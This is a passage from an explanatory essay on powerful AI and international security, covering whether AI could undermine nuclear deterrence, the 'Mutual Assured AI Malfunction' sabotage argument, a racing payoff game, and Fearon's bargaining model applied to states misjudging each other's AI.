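| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

A small margin could be decisive here. An improvement from 95 to 99.9 per cent would turn an attack that almost certainly fails into one that usually succeeds. Even then, the attacker would run a one-in-ten risk of losing several cities, which should deter most governments. The attacker might do better if the launchers shared a weakness, for instance if it could disable the command system that sends them all the order to fire.

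The defender can also respond. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent AI. They also note that AI may make these forces easier to protect in some ways.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is less confident that a defender could respond in time. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI made science much faster, an attacker might discover new ways to find submarines long before anyone could redesign them. But the attacker would also need time to build sensors to cover the oceans and enough weapons to hit every target at once, and its rivals would probably notice.

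### Sabotage and preventive war

Rivals who see a decisive advantage coming may act to prevent it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers may soon deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could give its owner dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States already have the means, such as cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may arise, not recommending attacks, and they think careful management could make it stable.

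The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on timing. A state can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack has clearly happened, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI before that AI is good enough to dominate, and nobody knows how to recognise that point. If progress accelerates, there may be very little warning. A government could act too late if it waits for proof, or attack an ordinary data centre if it acts on suspicion.

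Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not stop a determined rival, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. The history of preventive strikes is consistent with these doubts. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries they bombed had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme even when it alone had nuclear weapons.

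But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* likewise suggests that governments could consider their independence worth the risk of nuclear war. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already dispute its status.

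Belief in a decisive advantage also affects whether states race in the first place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the racers' own view as a game between two states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 2 |

The numbers are your payoffs, and only their order matters. Whatever the rival does, you do better by racing, although both states would prefer that neither raced than that both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because a race raises the risk of catastrophe, but racing remains the better choice on these figures. The 4, which is the payoff for racing alone, matters more because it may fall below 3 if no decisive advantage is available. Each state would then do best to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

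### When nobody knows whose AI is better

AI is much harder to count than British and German dreadnoughts were in 1914, and Rendall and colleagues expect different governments to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. Public tests may leave out the strongest systems, and which of two systems performs better can depend on something as simple as a deadline. Two states could therefore go to war because each expects to win.

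Fearon explained in 1995 why such disagreements are dangerous. War is costly, so there should be some division of whatever the states are fighting over that both prefer to fighting. But a state will not accept less than it expects to gain from war. If pA and pB are the two sides' own estimates of their chances of winning, and cA and cB are the costs of war as a share of what is at stake, a peaceful division is possible only if

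(pA − cA) + (pB − cB) ≤ 1

Suppose that war would cost each side a tenth of what is at stake, and that each believes its AI is 5 per cent better than the other's. Their estimates of winning depend on how decisive the contest is, which the exponent m measures in the contest success function:

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning each side expects | Least each side will accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
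| 1 | 51% | 41% | 82% |
| 10 | 62% | 52% | 104% |
| 50 | 92% | 82% | 164% |

When luck plays a large part in the fighting, the two sides have plenty of room for a deal despite their disagreement, but when small margins are decisive, there is no division that both would accept. So if Payne is right that marginal quality could decide a war, states also need to know their relative quality very precisely to avoid fighting one.

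A state that is ahead can't easily prove it. If it demonstrates its best system, its rival can copy what it sees or look for weaknesses, and if it only claims to be ahead, the rival has no reason to believe it. Both sides also have to judge quickly in a crisis, possibly from large amounts of AI-generated information, some of it false.

Fear of losing a nuclear deterrent makes this worse. A government that suspects an opponent's AI could find its missiles has a reason to launch early, even if the suspicion is wrong. It might also let a machine decide when to launch. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent, and they think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

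Uncertainty can also make war less likely. If each side feared that its own AI was 5 per cent worse than the other's, then at m = 50 each would expect to win only 8 per cent of the time, and both would gladly settle. AI might also help governments to monitor agreements and judge one another's strength more accurately. The danger comes from overconfidence, and an armed force that has tested its AI mainly against copies of the same AI could be badly overconfident and have no reason to suspect it.
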